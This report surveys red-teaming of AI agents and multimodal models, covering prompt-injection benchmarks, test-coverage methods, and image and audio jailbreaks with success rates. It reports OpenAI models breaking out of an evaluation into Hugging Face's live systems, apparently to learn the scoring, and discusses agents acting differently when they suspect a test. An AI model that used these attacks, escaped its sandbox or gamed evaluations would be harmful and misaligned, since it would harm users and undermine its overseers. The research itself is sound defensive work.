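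The researchers used the attacker to build a benchmark of 6,682 tasks. Of these, 2,806 are harmless and test whether the agent can do its job. In another 1,998 tasks, an outsider attacks an agent that is working for an innocent user, and in the remaining 1,878 the attack comes from the user. The researchers tested eight combinations of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and runs its tool calls.

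| Harness | Model | ASR, attack by an outsider | ASR, attack by the user | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |
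| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust of these agents, although OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against outsiders.

GPT-5.2 was tested in two harnesses, so the results show the harness's effect. Moving the model from OpenAI's kit to OpenClaw cut the success rate of attacks by outsiders from 46.7 to 35.6 percent and of attacks by users from 58.8 to 38.6 percent. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell by only two percentage points. Nobody could predict this difference by testing GPT-5.2 alone, as a chatbot.

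GPT-OSS-120B had the third-lowest ASR against outsiders, but it completed barely a third of the harmless tasks. In customer relationship management, it completed 4.2 percent of them and had an ASR of 9.3 percent, while GPT-5.4 completed 78.8 percent and had an ASR of 53.8 percent. GPT-OSS-120B often went along with the attacks and then failed to carry them out. An agent that can't do the job will pass many security tests, as with the missing customer numbers. Reports of an agent's ASR should therefore include the share of ordinary tasks it completes in the same environment.

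The attack's placement also mattered. GPT-5.4 fell for 83.3 percent of the attacks in skills but only 22.2 percent of those in ordinary material such as emails. A test environment that allows attacks in emails but has no skills would miss the agent's greatest weakness.

For DTap, the researchers developed each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1, with up to ten rounds of improvement, and the benchmark uses attacks that succeeded. They then replayed those attacks against all eight agents. The ASR is therefore the share of attacks known to work on a GPT-5.1 agent that also work on another agent. It doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary attack succeeds. When the researchers simply asked the agents to carry out the malicious goals, almost all of them refused. The ASR isn't an upper limit either, since an attacker who studied a particular agent could probably do better than one replaying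 attacks designed for another.

DTap's environments are dynamic, but its published benchmark is a fixed list of attacks, so developers could eventually train their models to resist those particular attacks. Testers can avoid this by using the automated attacker to generate new attacks against their own agent, but this costs more and makes the results harder to compare.

Building the platform took 17 red-teaming specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months and cost roughly $120,000 in fees for using AI models. That averages 2.4 hours and $18 for each task in the benchmark, or 320 hours for each of the 50 environments, though the total hours include writing the tasks and checking the results.

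Others can now use the platform because it is open source and accepts any agent that supports a common standard for connecting to tools. But it won't contain the bank's own payment system or its rules about who may approve a transfer. The bank would have to build those parts and update them whenever the real ones changed.

### Tests that reach real systems

The bank could instead test the assistant where it already runs, so that it wouldn't have to maintain a copy or check that the copy matches the original. In August, Red Hat (2026) released MiDojo, an open-source framework for doing this. Red Hat argues that resistance to attack depends on the model, the harness and the tools together, so testers should attack the whole system.

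If an attack works on a live payment system, it moves real money. Testers can use spare accounts, cap the payments or block the most dangerous tools. Each precaution makes the test a little less like ordinary use, and testers can't find failures that depend on a blocked tool.

An agent can also reach systems that nobody meant to include in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IBM, OpenAI said the models were looking for solutions stored there. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

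In IBM's coverage, a panelist argues that developers often train agents to finish a task by any available route, so strong boundaries are essential when researchers relax the usual safeguards. Security tests are an obvious case, since researchers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. They therefore need to check the isolation around such a test too, ideally before putting a capable agent inside.

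### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can't look for a test's scoring rules unless it suspects it is being tested. A cybersecurity exercise may make the test obvious, since it gives the agent a challenge to solve. People testing a bank assistant would prefer that the assistant not know. If it suspects a test and behaves more carefully as a result, the ASR will be lower than it would be with real customers.

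Many details can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. An inbox might contain nine emails, all from the same morning. Every customer might have a balance of exactly $1,000, or the payment tool might never be slow. The attack can also reveal the test if it is the only unusual thing in a nearly empty environment. Better records and tools remove some of these clues but not all, which is another reason to spend money on them. A more capable model may detect clues that the testers overlooked.

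An agent that recognises a test can also look less safe than it is. It might send a payment from a bank it has identified as fake because the payment would harm no one, and its ASR would then be too high. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always a bit worse than test behaviour.

They can look for signs of it by running the same attack in a crude environment and a more convincing one. A large difference in results would be an ambiguous warning, because a richer environment also gives the agent more to read and more ways to go wrong. Checking the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is more direct, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it. The bank could also compare its test results with logs of the assistant's real work. If the environment is a good copy, ordinary mistakes should show up in both at similar rates.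 Attacks are harder to compare, because the bank doesn't know how many real ones it has missed.

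## How much of an agent's possible failures the tests reach

A realistic environment lets a failure happen, but testers will see it only if they try the situation that triggers it. With an agent, that is often a particular sequence of tool calls, and there are far more possible sequences than tools.

*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email this week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, lists the files, exports the report and sends it. The agent has permission for all five calls, but together they send an internal report outside the company.

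Suppose the bank's assistant has 10 tools. Counting order and allowing repeats, the number of different three-call sequences is

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

An agent with n tools can make n^k different sequences of k calls, so ten tools allow 100,000 five-call sequences. Adding an eleventh tool creates 331 new three-call sequences.

Many of these sequences are pointless, such as looking up the same account three times. But each sequence is counted once even though it can cover very different situations, so testers have to choose the scenario as well as the sequence. For example, looking up an account, reading an email and transferring money could be a routine payment or a theft, depending on who wrote the email and where the money goes.

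### Failures that benchmarks miss

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen and colleagues (not the DTap team) studied what an agent can still do wrong once it has rules that prevent every failure in a benchmark. Their system, SafeAudit, writes new tests for the agent and measures how many expose failures that those rules don't prevent.

SafeAudit first gives a language model a description of the agent's tools. The model outlines sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and ways each could go wrong. An agent can fail when it looks something up, for example by silently picking one of two customers with the same name, or when it acts, for example by paying an account number that has gone out of date since an earlier step. It can also fail to check whether the payment went through.

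SafeAudit then turns each outline into full tests with different users, such as a startup's finance chief running payroll or a nonprofit's treasurer paying out grants. The users also differ in how much they leave to the agent. Some are just in a hurry, while others have told it not to ask for confirmation.

These users don't have to be malicious. Chen and colleagues wanted to find failures where the agent mishandles a complicated situation. The harm is in the tool call, so a filter that checks the agent's language won't catch a wrong account number. In one case, a user wanted an agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied in the right thread but took the link from a forwarded message in another thread, and that link might have been malicious.

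To measure what a benchmark misses, the researchers needed a way to tell whether two failures are really different. Wording is a poor guide, because two tests can look nothing alike and expose the same weakness. They instead count a failure as new if preventing it takes a rule that the benchmark didn't already supply. A language model writes a specific rule for each benchmark test, such as (to invent one for the bank) "you must ask which customer is meant if a search returns several". The researchers reduce these to a small set that stops all the benchmark's unsafe cases, then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. The result is

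uncovered rate = generated tests still unsafe under all the rules ÷ all generated tests

They applied this to four environments from each of three benchmarks, with 500 generated tests per environment. Averaging their results over the four environments gives these uncovered rates:

| Benchmark | Agent running GPT-4o-mini | Agent running Claude 3.5 Haiku | Agent running Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
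| Agent-SafetyBench (everyday tasks) | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm (harmful uses of tools) | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety (misuse of external tools) | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks miss more than 20 percent of unsafe behaviour. They have shown that an agent can have rules against everything in a benchmark and still fail in many other ways, but their percentages are harder to interpret.

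An uncovered rate of 60 percent is a share of the tests that SafeAudit generated, not of all failures. Those tests include some that the agent would have handled safely without any rules, so a generator that wrote more easy tests would make the same benchmark look more complete.

The rate also depends heavily on the agent. On the same benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the uncovered rate was three times as high with GPT-4o-mini as with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama may have been worse at finishing tasks, including harmful ones. Agents also differ in how well they apply a rule to an unfamiliar case. If an agent has a relevant rule and ignores it, the test counts as uncovered even though the benchmark contained that kind of failure.

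In a separate check, the researchers classified failures by what went wrong, at what point, and in what kind of scenario. In most environments, more than half of the failures they found had no match in the benchmark. That supports their conclusion, but it also suggests that a good share were of kinds already in the benchmark.

The uncovered rate was much lower for stronger models. In five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, it ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5, compared with 27.8 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3-32B. The "more than 20 percent" figure therefore doesn't hold for every agent, and GPT-5 is no longer a recent model. The main judge was 91.5 percent accurate, so its mistakes could account for a noticeable part of GPT-5's remaining failures.

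As SafeAudit generated more tests, the uncovered rate rose at first and then levelled off. This could mean that SafeAudit had found most of the failures it can reach, but there may be many others that its tests would never trigger. SafeAudit doesn't use the results of earlier tests to write new ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding this feedback.

### Wider searches

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that varies the exact harm, the tool calls that lead to it, and the source of the danger. For leaked information, for example, one test involves a social security number and another a company password. The request to send the number might come from the user or from an email the agent reads. The system shows the model that writes the tests the earlier ones for the same harm and requires it to write a different one. This covered about 2.5 times as many harms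 and twice as many tool sequences as simpler ways of generating tests.

The system makes the tests harder to resist only after that, using records of what the agent did in earlier attempts. It must keep the original harm and the expected tool calls. Otherwise, a search for success alone could keep returning to the few attacks that work best.

The SafeAudit paper compared its system with an adapted version of SIRAJ, and SafeAudit had the higher uncovered rate in 31 of 36 environment-model pairs. SIRAJ was built for a somewhat different task and was adapted by a competitor, so the result isn't strong evidence against it.

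*T-MAP* (2026) organises the search as a grid of eight kinds of risk and eight styles of attack. For each of the 64 cells, the system keeps the best attack it has found. It fills weak cells by adapting attacks that worked elsewhere, and it keeps a record of which tool calls tend to succeed or fail after which others. The researchers ran it against an agent based on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including Gmail, Slack and a web browser, and compared it with four simpler methods. These are averages over the five environments, with the number of completed attacks worked out from the percentages:

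| Method | Cells where the agent refused | Cells where the attack did its full harm | Completed attacks, out of 64 | Different tool sequences among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Repeated fresh prompts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Refining each cell's own attack | 50.3% | 15.6% | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Adapting attacks from other cells | 23.1% | 32.5% | 20.8 | 12.8 |
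| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 37.0 | 21.8 |

Writing one prompt per cell puts a test in all 64 cells, which counts as full coverage on a checklist. But an attack did its full harm in only about one of them, so a category that contains a test may still be almost untested.

Refusal rates are also misleading. When the system adapted attacks from other cells without T-MAP's record of tool calls, the agent refused 23.1 percent of the time and fully carried out the harm 32.5 percent of the time. In the remaining 44.4 percent, it tried but hit an error or did only part of the damage. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a success would report an attack success rate of 77 percent.

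T-MAP found the most tool sequences, mainly because it succeeded more often. About 59 percent of its completed attacks used a distinct sequence, compared with 62 percent for the next-best method and over 90 percent for the weaker ones. Repeats become more common as successes accumulate, so its lower percentage isn't a flaw in T-MAP. However, a raw count of sequences partly measures the strength of the attack.

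Similarity in meaning between prompts was even less informative. All four simpler methods scored 0.52 on this measure, although they ranged from 1.2 to 12.8 successful sequences. Testers who want variety in what an agent does have to count its actions, because variety in the prompts is a poor measure of it.

Both SIRAJ and T-MAP use a language model to choose which tools to combine. Jung and colleagues at Meta argue that models favour combinations that were common in their training data and neglect unfamiliar ones, particularly when an agent gains access to a new service. Their system, X-AgentRed, instead builds its combinations from a map of the tools.

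For each tool, a model lists what the tool needs to run, what it changes, and what harm the change could contribute to. The system links two tools when one produces something the other needs, such as a tool that creates documents and one that shares them. The system then picks a harm, starts from a tool that could cause it, and follows the links backwards at random to build a path. A model writes a realistic scenario around this path. The user's request must be harmless and possible to complete safely, so any harm goes against what the user wanted.

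After a harmful result, the system swaps some of the less important tools for their neighbours on the map to see if the problem appears elsewhere. If the agent gets stuck, the system corrects its list of what the blocked tool needs and rebuilds the earlier steps.

Jung and colleagues tested each of four agents on 250 scenarios, in a simulation with 30 services and 914 tools. They compared X-AgentRed with STAC, which combines individually harmless tool calls into a harmful sequence, and TRACE, which splits a harmful task into smaller ones.

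| Method | Scenarios that ended in harm | Share of the 914 tools used at least once |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% |
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% |

X-AgentRed found more harm than STAC and used about three times as many tools. Some of that extra reach probably comes from its longer tests, since it also made about three times as many calls. More than half of the 914 tools were never used. Even when a tool is used once, nearly all of its combinations with other tools remain untried, because 914 tools allow roughly 764 million three-call sequences.

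The share of harmful scenarios ranged from 7.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6 percent for GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the attacks and simulated the tools. It may have been the safest of the four agents, or it may have been bad at thinking of situations that would fool it. The researchers ran each combination once, with a single attacker model, so their results can't separate these explanations.

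### How much the attacker matters

Humanbound, a company that sells agent testing, reported a small trial in *Not every model makes a good attacker* (Pahwa, 2026) in which only the attacker was supposed to change. The target was a customer-support bot that could look up orders and issue refunds. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its instructions told it to resolve requests in as few steps as possible. Two attacker models each had two runs of 97 conversations, with up to eight turns per conversation. Pahwa counted a success whenever the log of tool calls contained a refund for an order that didn't exist.

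OpenAI's gpt-6-luna succeeded in 7 conversations in one run and 10 in the other, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 41 and 50. Some of the refunds were for $0.00. Over both runs, gpt-6-luna had 5 successes and DeepSeek had 65 if we count only conversations where the first bad refund was at least a dollar.

According to Pahwa, DeepSeek played a pushy but believable customer, while gpt-6-luna often undermined itself by adding warnings against issuing a refund without confirmation. It also sometimes took on the bot's role and refused requests. Pahwa didn't test whether either habit explains the gap.

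The article advertises Humanbound's product, and Humanbound benefits if readers decide they need more testing. Still, Pahwa acknowledges that the trial used one deliberately weak bot, that the two DeepSeek runs went through different hosting companies, and that 28 conversations in one of those runs ended in errors. The trial is decent evidence that the choice of attacker can matter enormously, but it provides little evidence about which model is the better attacker in general.

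Both attackers did find the same failure, so anyone who ran all 97 conversations would have learned that the bot gives out false refunds. The choice matters more in a short test. Over both runs, gpt-6-luna succeeded in 8.8 percent of conversations and DeepSeek in 46.9 percent. If conversations are independent, the chance that five of them all fail is

(1 − 0.088)^5 ≈ 63 percent for gpt-6-luna

(1 − 0.469)^5 ≈ 4 percent for DeepSeek

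If a tool uses a weak attacker and makes only a few attempts at each of hundreds of possible failures, it could miss most of them. Its low attack success rate and poor coverage would then have the same cause.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested jailbreaks on more than 500 attacker-target pairs. Attackers with greater general ability succeeded more often, and the gap in ability between attacker and target predicted the success rate against a given target. An attacker that was strong enough to test last year's agent may therefore be too weak to test this year's, and a falling attack success rate could partly reflect the attacker's relative weakness.

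Training a model specifically to attack agents can make up for lower general ability. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and its success rate doubled, overtaking that of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The method of attack can matter just as much. *Attackers stopped shipping malware to AI agents. They ship instructions* (Sofia_ Humanbound, 2026) relays a result from the UK AI Security Institute's test of a model that monitors agents for misbehaviour. The monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 percent of attacks, depending only on how the testers had generated them.

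A coverage claim should therefore name the attacker and its number of attempts per failure. By default, Humanbound's tool uses the same model to attack the agent and judge the result, so a user who switches models and compares the scores can't tell whether the attacker or the judge caused a difference. Pahwa avoided this problem by counting refunds in the log.

### Coverage without a complete list

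All these measures count coverage only against a list that someone has drawn up, so a failure that nobody thought of doesn't lower the figure. The list is 64 cells in *T-MAP* and ten kinds of harm in X-AgentRed. A company using Rampart works from its own threat model, and Microsoft suggests adding a test whenever the agent gets a new tool. *T-MAP* warns that filling its grid isn't a definitive measure of diversity.

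The objection is right about any figure presented as a share of all possible failures, but some lists can be completed without having to imagine failures. The bank knows which 10 tools its assistant has, so it can check whether its tests have used all 100 ordered pairs of them. If they have used only 30, the bank knows that the other 70 are untested. Testing all 100 wouldn't show that the pairs are safe, because the same two calls might pay the right customer in the test and the wrong one next week.

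It's also possible to show that a list is incomplete without having a complete one, as Chen and colleagues did. One failure that the benchmark's rules don't prevent is enough. But if SafeAudit found no such failures, that wouldn't show the benchmark is thorough, because SafeAudit might be searching in the wrong places.

A method from ecology goes a bit further. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, ecologists catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers could treat failures the same way. Suppose one search finds 60 failures in the bank's assistant, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The second search rediscovered 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests that it finds about half of whatever is there. Its 50 failures would then imply a total of about

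60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the searches found 80 different failures, so about 20 would remain. Nobody had to list the 100 in advance.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Two language models with similar training will probably find the same easy failures and miss the same strange ones, making the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Testers also have to decide when two failures count as the same, and Chen and colleagues' test of whether one rule prevents both would be a reasonable start.

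The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and it improves as the searches become less alike. A bank could pair a system that asks a model for ideas with one that works from a map of the tools, and use a different attacker model for each. It could also bring in people, for instance through the kind of competition NIST describes, where participants try to develop new attacks.

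## Attacks through images and sound

Many assistants now accept pictures and speech as well as text, so testers have to choose both which situations to try and what form the input takes. A customer might send the bank's assistant a photograph of a letter or talk to it by phone. An agent that operates a computer works largely from screenshots.

### How a model takes in pictures and speech

A language model splits text into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. To handle pictures, developers add an encoder, a second network that typically cuts a picture into small squares and converts each square into a similar list. The language model then processes the lists from the text and the picture together.

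In older voice systems, one program transcribes the recording and a text model answers the transcript. Many newer models process sound directly through an audio encoder, which makes them faster and preserves the speaker's tone of voice. But the transcript was useful for security because an ordinary text filter could check it. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, note that spoken jailbreaks have been particularly effective against systems with no transcript to inspect.

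Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mostly by training them on text examples. *SpeechJBB* (2026) attributes this to developers writing their safety policies and system prompts mainly in English. A request means the same thing whether someone types, photographs or speaks it, but each form reaches the model as different numbers. The refusal should carry over to images and speech if the model learned to respond to the meaning, but it may not if the model partly learned to respond to typed wording.

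*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) compared how models responded to typed harmful requests with and without an accompanying recording of silence or background noise. The recordings hid nothing and added no meaning, yet all five open models in the study (models that anyone can download) gave more harmful or borderline replies with at least one of them. For Voxtral, the increase reached 20 percentage points. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to disguise a harmful request, because adding audio can weaken a model's refusals by itself.

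### The main kinds of attack

The simplest image attack, which garak uses, puts the harmful request in a picture as written text. The accompanying typed question is harmless, so a filter that reads only typed text misses the request. Other attacks split the request between picture and text, so that each part looks harmless alone and the meaning is clear only when the model combines them.

An attacker can record a spoken request and alter the audio, for example by changing its pitch, while keeping it clear to a human listener. An attacker can also mix speech with other sounds, such as a second voice or background noise, so that the harmful part is only one element of the audio the model receives.

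Researchers have also attacked models by making calculated changes to pixels or sound waves that are too small for people to notice. Calculating these changes often requires access to a model's inner workings, which someone testing a commercial model doesn't have.

### What the frameworks tested

*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten red-teaming frameworks, including its own. It lists eight as text-only, including PyRIT. OmniSafeBench-MM handled images, and OpenRT handled both text and images. None of the ten handled sound.

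The comparison makes the gap look slightly wider than it was. It leaves out garak and its single audio probe, and it lists PyRIT as text-only, possibly because it counts attack methods from peer-reviewed papers rather than converters. Companies have done more since then. Dreadnode's *End-to-end multimodal AI red teaming* (2026) announced support in July for testing models with images, audio and video.

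OpenRT includes 37 attack methods, ten of which use images. Wang and colleagues ran most of the 37 against 20 models. These are the success rates of four image attacks on three of the newer ones:

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request written in a picture | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Request in coded form, split between picture and text | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% |
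| Picture altered to look unlike the model's safety training | 65.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| Pictures and text devised by another model | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% |

Writing a request as text in an image is the oldest of these four attacks, and it now mostly fails. It is also the only one that garak tests. A company that scanned Claude Haiku 4.5 with garak could therefore report an attack success rate of around 1.5 percent, even though another image attack succeeds 75 percent of the time. Testing only one of the other three attacks would not be enough either, because models differ in which attack they are most vulnerable to.

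Developers also seem to fix these weaknesses one at a time. The coded attack's success rate fell from 68 percent against GPT-5.1 to 4.5 percent against GPT-5.2, while the success rate of the altered pictures went from 62.5 to 65 percent. OpenAI may have trained the newer model on something close to the coded attack, or a filter may now catch it.

Text attacks are dangerous too. The strongest one in the same study succeeded 99 percent of the time against GPT-5.2, 74 percent against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100 percent against Gemini 3 Pro.

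### How much a picture adds

Attacks that put text in images worked much better on some earlier models. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested seven models in October 2025. Judging by the counts, its 1,900 prompts appear to be 190 requests in ten forms each: one typed, three as pictures and six as speech. The requests covered general harms, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers.

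Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o received the pictures. Typed requests rarely succeeded. Against the Llama 4 models, 75 percent of the CBRN requests succeeded when written in a picture, and 89 percent succeeded when the picture also broke up the key words.

The subject of a request mattered as much as its form. For general harms, plain text in an image succeeded only about 9 percent of the time against the Llama 4 models, so a tester who tried images but no CBRN requests would have missed most of the problem.

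GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V did better, with peak rates of 17 to 24 percent on the CBRN requests. Kumar and colleagues describe a weakness above 70 percent "across all models", but their own results contradict this.

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling and Combination* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, August 2026) reported higher rates. The system has a library of 30 ways to disguise a request, half for text and half for pictures. A language model picks six that fit together, another step writes the text, and an image generator draws the picture. If the target refuses, the system can try again up to ten times.

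The researchers tested 350 requests on each of five models, and the attack succeeded 95.48 percent of the time on average. The success rate was 97.7 percent for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the three smaller open models, the rates were 99.7 percent for LLaVA-1.6, 99.1 percent for InternVL-3.5 and 83.1 percent for VLGuard, which has extra safety training for images.

It would be easy to read this as the success rate of image attacks. However, the researchers also tested the two halves of the attack separately, using GPT-5 and the 50 requests about illegal activities:

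| What the system disguised | Requests that succeeded | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | Not given |
| Picture only | 24% | 8.70 |
| Text only | 94% | 2.42 |
| Both | 100% | 1.90 |

Most of the attack's strength on GPT-5 came from its disguised text, which succeeded on its own with 47 of the 50 requests. Adding a disguised picture brought the total to 50. When only the picture was disguised, the typed text still contained the original harmful request, and GPT-5's outer filter often caught it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work if the picture contained the whole request.

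Zhao and colleagues also tested requests written as plain text in a picture. These succeeded 5.7 percent of the time against GPT-5, slightly less often than typed requests (7.7 percent), but 83.1 percent of the time against LLaVA-1.6, compared with 33.4 percent for typed requests. Whether a picture gets past a model's safety training evidently depends heavily on the model.

### Altered speech and mixed sounds

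Kumar and colleagues sent their spoken requests to GPT-4o's audio version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software read the CBRN requests aloud and the recording was not altered, 25 percent succeeded against GPT-4o's audio version and 19 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a simple alteration to the recording, 74 percent succeeded against GPT-4o's audio version and 75 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester who only converted the text to speech would have found about a third of the successes against GPT-4o's audio version. On general harms, most alterations succeeded less than 10 percent of the time.

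Some of the percentages are based on few requests. One alteration succeeded on 63.3 percent of the child exploitation requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. That appears to be 19 successes out of 30, so the true rate could be from about 46 to 78 percent. The paper also contrasts a success rate of 0 percent for typed requests to GPT-4o with 74 percent for spoken ones, but the typed figure seems to come from the version that takes images, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the two versions.

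*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that mix sounds. Its benchmark, SACRED-Bench, first appeared in November 2025 and has three kinds of recording: harmful speech that overlaps with harmless speech, harmless speech over harmful background sounds, and a conversation that contains harmful material. The attacker pairs the conversation with a typed question that looks innocent but refers to what the speakers said.

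| Model | Overlapping speech | Harmful background sound | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 99.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 88.6% | 63.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 69.0% | 87.2% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 49.3% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The overall attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 66.75 percent, but this figure mixes two kinds of failure. For overlapping speech and background sound, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the recording was suitable for a small child, and counted the attack as successful if the model approved the recording. GPT-4o's 99.6 percent therefore means it almost never objected to the background sounds. That would be a serious fault in a product that screens recordings, but GPT-4o didn't help anyone do something harmful.

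Yang and colleagues also played the models 400 harmless recordings, and no model raised false alarms on more than 5 percent of them. They take this as a sign that the models don't refuse too much, but a model that ignored the background and approved everything would also stay below 5 percent. Qwen2-Audio came close to approving everything. It approved every harmful recording in two of the three categories and objected to 1.25 percent of the harmless ones.

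The conversation test is closer to a jailbreak, since the model has to provide harmful information, but sound may not account for most of its successes. Against the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, 58 percent of the harmful instructions worked when typed directly, 65 percent when spoken, and 78.6 percent when presented as a conversation with a typed question. The conversation therefore added about 21 percentage points to the typed rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the main judge and a target, though the researchers checked its verdicts against those of a person and another model.

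### What synthetic speech leaves out

Both studies used synthetic speech. Such recordings show whether a model refuses harmful spoken requests, but they usually contain one clear voice that finishes speaking before the model replies. Real callers hesitate, interrupt, have accents and call from noisy streets.

Putting text prompts into images tests whether a model reads and obeys writing, but it is a weak test of how the model handles requests whose meaning depends on a pictured object or scene.

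Feng and colleagues converted 100 harmful requests to speech and played them to ten open models. On average, 7.1 percent of the plain recordings got a harmful reply. The rate rose to 45.8 percent when the researchers made 20 versions of each request, varying how the software spoke it, including the accent, emotion, age and language, and counted a success if any version worked. When the 20 versions instead altered the recording, for example by adding noise or an echo, the success rate was 22.3 percent.

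Having 20 tries probably accounts for some of both increases. The researchers didn't report results for 20 repeats of the plain recording, which would have shown how much. But the number of tries doesn't explain why varying the voice worked twice as well as altering the recording. Changing the language also changes the words, so not all of the effect comes from the sound of the voice.

Varying the voice took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 3.3 seconds for a plain recording. Running 5,000 tests one at a time would therefore take more than four days with varied voices and less than five hours with plain recordings.

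Synthetic voices can also make a problem look worse than it is. Earlier work found that synthetic accents strongly affected safety. Savoldi and colleagues instead compared recordings of real native and non-native English speakers. The difference was negligible or statistically insignificant for five of the eight models. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which more often misunderstood non-native speakers and gave harmless replies that didn't address the request. The sample was small, so the study could have missed modest effects. A company that wants to know how its assistant responds to callers with accents should still test it with recordings of real speakers.

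A set of recordings also can't test a live conversation. Some newer models are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they talk, so a caller can interrupt them. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) played the same spoken jailbreak to four open full-duplex models at different moments after a harmful request. One of them, PersonaPlex, gave harmful replies to 6.5 percent of the requests in one set with no jailbreak, 40.3 percent when the jailbreak interrupted its reply, and 31.2 percent when the attacker waited for it to finish.

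An ordinary turn-by-turn test would therefore have found most, but not all, of PersonaPlex's weakness. Interrupting the model helped attacks less consistently on a second set of requests. For another model, BayLing-Duplex, the share of harmful replies fell from 41.2 to 15.3 percent after an interruption. Roh and colleagues warn that this may not mean the model was safer, since the interruption may have cut off its answer.

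Results from live tests are hard to compare across models. An automated caller that reacts to each model will interrupt at different moments and say different things, as *EchoChain* (2026) points out about an earlier benchmark. A model that does worse may therefore have had a harder conversation. Keeping the timing of interruptions the same makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, because real callers' timing varies.

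### Speech in other languages

Safety tests of speech models have mostly been in English. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found 11 that described a safety evaluation and said which languages it covered. Only three were tested in languages besides English: Raon Speech, SeaLLMs-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. Raon Speech was tested in English and Korean. Phi-4-Multimodal was tested in eight languages, using data that Microsoft hasn't made public.

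To build a better test, 52 researchers volunteered to prepare and record harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In the spoken tests, a model received the harmful part as a recording of a real voice, along with a short typed question about it. Other tests paired a typed request with silence or noise. None of the requests used a jailbreak. On average, the eight models gave unsafe replies to 5.1 percent of the English requests and 10 percent of the requests in other languages.

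These are the results for six of the models, with all languages combined:

| Model | Unsafe | Borderline | Harmless only because the model misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% |

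The open models account for most of the gap between languages. Voxtral's unsafe rate reached 28 percent in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points above its rate in English. Phi-4-Multimodal did badly even though its developer had tested it in more languages than the others in the review.

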